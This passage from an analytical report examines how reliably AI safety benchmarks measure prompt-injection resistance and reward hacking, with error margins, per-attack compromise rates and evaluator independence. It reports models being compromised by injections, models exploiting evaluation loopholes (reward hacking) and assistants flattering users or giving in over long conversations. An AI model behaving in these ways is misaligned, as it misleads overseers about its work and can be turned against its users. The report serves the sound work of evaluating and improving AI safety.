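The 95% margin of error is about twice that, or 9 points, so the true rate could plausibly be between 21% and 39%. The table gives the margin for other scores and set sizes, including 500 prompts (Fortress's public set) and 700 (Alice's seven sets combined).

| Measured rate | 100 prompts | 500 prompts | 700 prompts |
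|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | ±9.8 points | ±4.4 points | ±3.7 points |
| 20% | ±7.8 points | ±3.5 points | ±3.0 points |
| 5% | ±4.3 points | ±1.9 points | ±1.6 points |

A change in score is harder to measure than a single score because it combines the errors of two measurements. If the success rate falls from 30% to 20% on a new set of 100 prompts after training, the 10-point improvement has a margin of error of about 12 points, so it could be chance. The firm would need about 290 prompts in each round to have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall from 30% to 20%.

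The firm could use fewer prompts if it ran the same ones before and after training and applied the paired method that Abbas and colleagues recommend for Inspect. If training fixed 12 failures and introduced two new ones, the margin of error would shrink to about 7 points and the improvement would probably be real. But the firm would have to keep those prompts out of the training data.

Running all seven sets also raises the chance of a false positive. If training had no effect and each of the seven independent comparisons had a 5% chance of showing a significant change by luck, the chance of at least one false positive would be $1 - 0.95^7$, or about 30%. A developer who reported only the set that improved most could mislead readers even if the reported numbers were accurate.

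Similar prompts also make a test less informative than its size suggests. Suppose 100 prompts consist of 20 scenarios, each worded in five ways. A model that falls for one wording will probably fall for others. If the correlation between results for the same scenario is $\rho$, the set is worth only

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{100}{1 + 4\rho}$$

independent prompts. With $\rho = 0.5$, that is 33, and the margin for a score of 20% grows from 7.8 points to 13.6.

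Zou argues in *Current State of AI Agent Security* that fixed benchmarks create a false sense of security because their attacks don't adapt to the system under test. A larger fixed set would narrow the margin of error in the building firm's estimate of how its agent handles those attacks, but it wouldn't measure how the agent would handle an attacker who studied it and tried again.

### Results before and after training

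Nobody appears to have published before-and-after results for the complete Model Risk Bench cycle. The closest evidence comes from earlier work by Nvidia and its partners. Nvidia reported results for a previous safety recipe, and Hirundo, a contributor to the suite, tested a method that edits a model's weights to remove unwanted behaviour. In October, Alice described two projects in which AI21 and Inflection AI trained Nvidia's models with Alice's data.

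| Developer and model | Reported change in safety | Reported effect on useful behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, an open-weight model | Security score rose from 56% to 63% | No measurable loss of accuracy |
| Hirundo, Gemma 3 12B | 90.8% reduction in prompt injections | Average performance rose by 0.4% |
| Hirundo, GPT-OSS | 60% reduction in prompt injections | Scores preserved on three benchmarks |
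| AI21, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Resilience to prompt injection rose by 41 points | Described as maintained, without a figure |
| Inflection AI, Nemotron 3 Super | Alignment score rose by 30% | 1.6% unnecessary refusals |

These results suggest that training can make an open model safer, but each developer reported its own results, and most didn't say how often attacks still succeeded. A 90.8% reduction could mean that successful injections fell from 50% to 4.6% or from 5% to 0.5%. Nvidia's security score is the share of garak's probes on which a model does better than average, so a model could improve its score and remain vulnerable to many attacks if the average model is weak.

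There is even less evidence about how the models handle legitimate requests. Hirundo used general benchmarks, including tests of mathematics and instruction following. A model could keep its scores on these and still start refusing a nurse's question about a dangerous dose. Inflection AI did measure unnecessary refusals, and the rate of 1.6% sounds low, but Alice doesn't give the rate from before the training.

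Inflection AI's project shows why a prompt set may not be enough to test for some risks. The company wanted its assistant to avoid flattering users or encouraging unhealthy attachment, problems that may develop only over many turns. Alice created more than 20 personas, some vulnerable and some manipulative, and used them in long conversations. A set of 100 separate prompts would miss a model that behaves well at first but gives in on the thirtieth message.

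### What the Frontier Hazard Tracker measured

Gray Swan (2026) says the tracker makes independent safety evaluations public because developers keep many of their own results private. The tracker covers 17 benchmarks, 12 of which Gray Swan developed with Nvidia for Model Risk Bench. Gray Swan lists its prompt injection test separately from those 12.

iAfrica, in an account of TechCrunch's report on the tracker, gives the figures as the share of cases in which a model was compromised within 15 attacks. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* calls them attack success rates, which readers could easily mistake for the chance that a single attack works. If $P$ is the chance that at least one of 15 attacks succeeds and the attacks are independent, the chance for each attack is

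$$p = 1 - (1-P)^{1/15}$$

| Model | Compromised within 15 attacks | Implied rate per attack |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 94.3% | 17.4% |
| Moonshot Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64.7% | 6.7% |
| Google Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.5% | 0.17% |
| Google Gemini 4 Argon | 2.3% | 0.16% |

The right-hand column is a minimum, because attacks on the same scenario are rarely independent. If one fails, the next is more likely to fail too. For example, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* describes an earlier Gray Swan benchmark in which a single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time. Independent attacks at that rate would almost certainly have succeeded at least once in 100 attempts, but the measured figure was 63%.

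Neither Gray Swan's announcement nor the news accounts state whether external guardrails were running. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, told TechCrunch that a company hosting an open model wants to know that "by default, it has reasonable alignment built in". This suggests that the test measured the open models without added protection. An outside tester may be unable to switch off the guardrails that a closed model's provider runs. The test may therefore have compared a Nemotron model without guardrails to a Gemini model with Google's filters.

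Filters probably don't explain the whole gap, though. VentureBeat reports that safeguards on one of Anthropic's models reduced the chance of a breach within 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%. That reduction is useful but much smaller than the difference between 94.3% and 2.3%.

An operator could put a guardrail in front of Nemotron too. Meta's two LlamaFirewall guardrails together stopped about nine in ten of the successful attacks in its recordings. If a guardrail did equally well here, and each attack had a 17.4% chance of succeeding against Nemotron without it, at least one of 15 independent attacks would still succeed about 23% of the time. The resistance trained into the model therefore matters even to operators who use a guardrail.

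The tracker doesn't show that open models are worse at everything. It also measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to get a high score without doing the task. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports that open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst, but two closed models had higher rates, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In the terrorism test that CBS News reported, unmodified open and closed models scored about the same.

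OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of reward hacking, 0.8%, across 25 scenarios. A single run of each scenario, scored pass or fail, would give a multiple of 4%, so Gray Swan must have run them repeatedly or given partial scores. Repeated runs improve the estimate for those 25 scenarios but don't test new kinds of loophole, so a small difference between two models near the top may depend mostly on which scenarios Gray Swan chose.

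### Why Nemotron's score is a baseline

Gray Swan published its result on the day Nvidia launched Model Risk Bench. Gray Swan tested a model that Nvidia had already released, so developers can use the 94.3% score as a baseline for judging a version trained with the suite. The score would be evidence against Model Risk Bench only if Nvidia had already used the suite to train this model and the training had failed.

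AI21 trained the same Nemotron model with Alice's environments before the suite came out. If the resulting 41-point gain carried over exactly to Gray Swan's test, the rate of compromise would fall sharply, but an attacker with 15 tries would still succeed about 53% of the time.

There is little reason to expect the gain to carry over exactly, because results depend heavily on the test. *ENT-IPI Bench* (Cohen and Segal, August 2026) reported Alice's tests of eight leading models as office agents in 147 scenarios. Every frontier model failed most of the scenarios, whereas the best models in Gray Swan's tests were compromised in fewer than 3% of cases. Gray Swan tested newer models, including two from Google's Gemini 4 family, but the two sets of tests also used different attacks.

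A fair trial would compare the original Nemotron model with a copy trained using the suite. An outside evaluator would give both the same ordinary tasks and test both with attacks the trainers had never had access to. The attacks should be secret because models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, as Max Fenkell of Scale AI says in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Nemotron's open weights would help in such a trial because any competent laboratory could train the copy, whereas only Google or someone it authorised could do the same with Gemini.

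### How independent the evaluators are

Gray Swan funds its own public evaluations, keeps editorial control over the findings and has published a policy on conflicts of interest. It also ranked its partner Nvidia's model last for prompt injection, which is good evidence that it didn't shape that result to please Nvidia.

But Gray Swan has other commercial ties. It sells a tool that attacks customers' agents and a guardrail that blocks attacks, so alarming results could bring it business. It also runs private evaluations for AI laboratories, and its *Latest News* page describes it as trusted by every major frontier lab. The March paper on its injection competition, by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), has co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, and the US and British governments' AI testing bodies.

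These ties could affect a ranking even if Gray Swan is honest. A laboratory that receives Gray Swan's private test results can train its next model against similar attacks. The model may then do better on Gray Swan's public benchmark than against attackers with a different style. There is no evidence that this explains the low scores for Gemini or Claude, but a test by an organisation with no access to Gray Swan's attacks would help rule it out.

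Artificial Analysis, an independent company that compares AI models, ranks open and closed models in its Safety Index using the risk taxonomy that Nvidia and Microsoft wrote. The index tests how models handle both harmful and legitimate requests. A shared taxonomy makes results easier to compare, since two testers who report on data protection will mean roughly the same thing.

But evaluators who share a taxonomy can also share its omissions. Gray Swan's 12 enterprise benchmarks cover the same five categories. A buyer may count good results on Model Risk Bench, the Safety Index and those 12 benchmarks as three separate confirmations that a model is safe, but all three may miss a risk that the taxonomy leaves out or defines badly. Gray Swan reduces this problem by also testing for hazards that those 12 don't cover, including reward hacking and help with chemical or biological weapons.

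Anyone can propose changes to the taxonomy, and Gray Swan lets anyone reuse its results under a Creative Commons license that requires attribution. Outsiders can use the results alone to recalculate a ranking or calculate its margin of error. To check whether Gray Swan correctly judged that an attack succeeded, they would also need the attack and the model's response.
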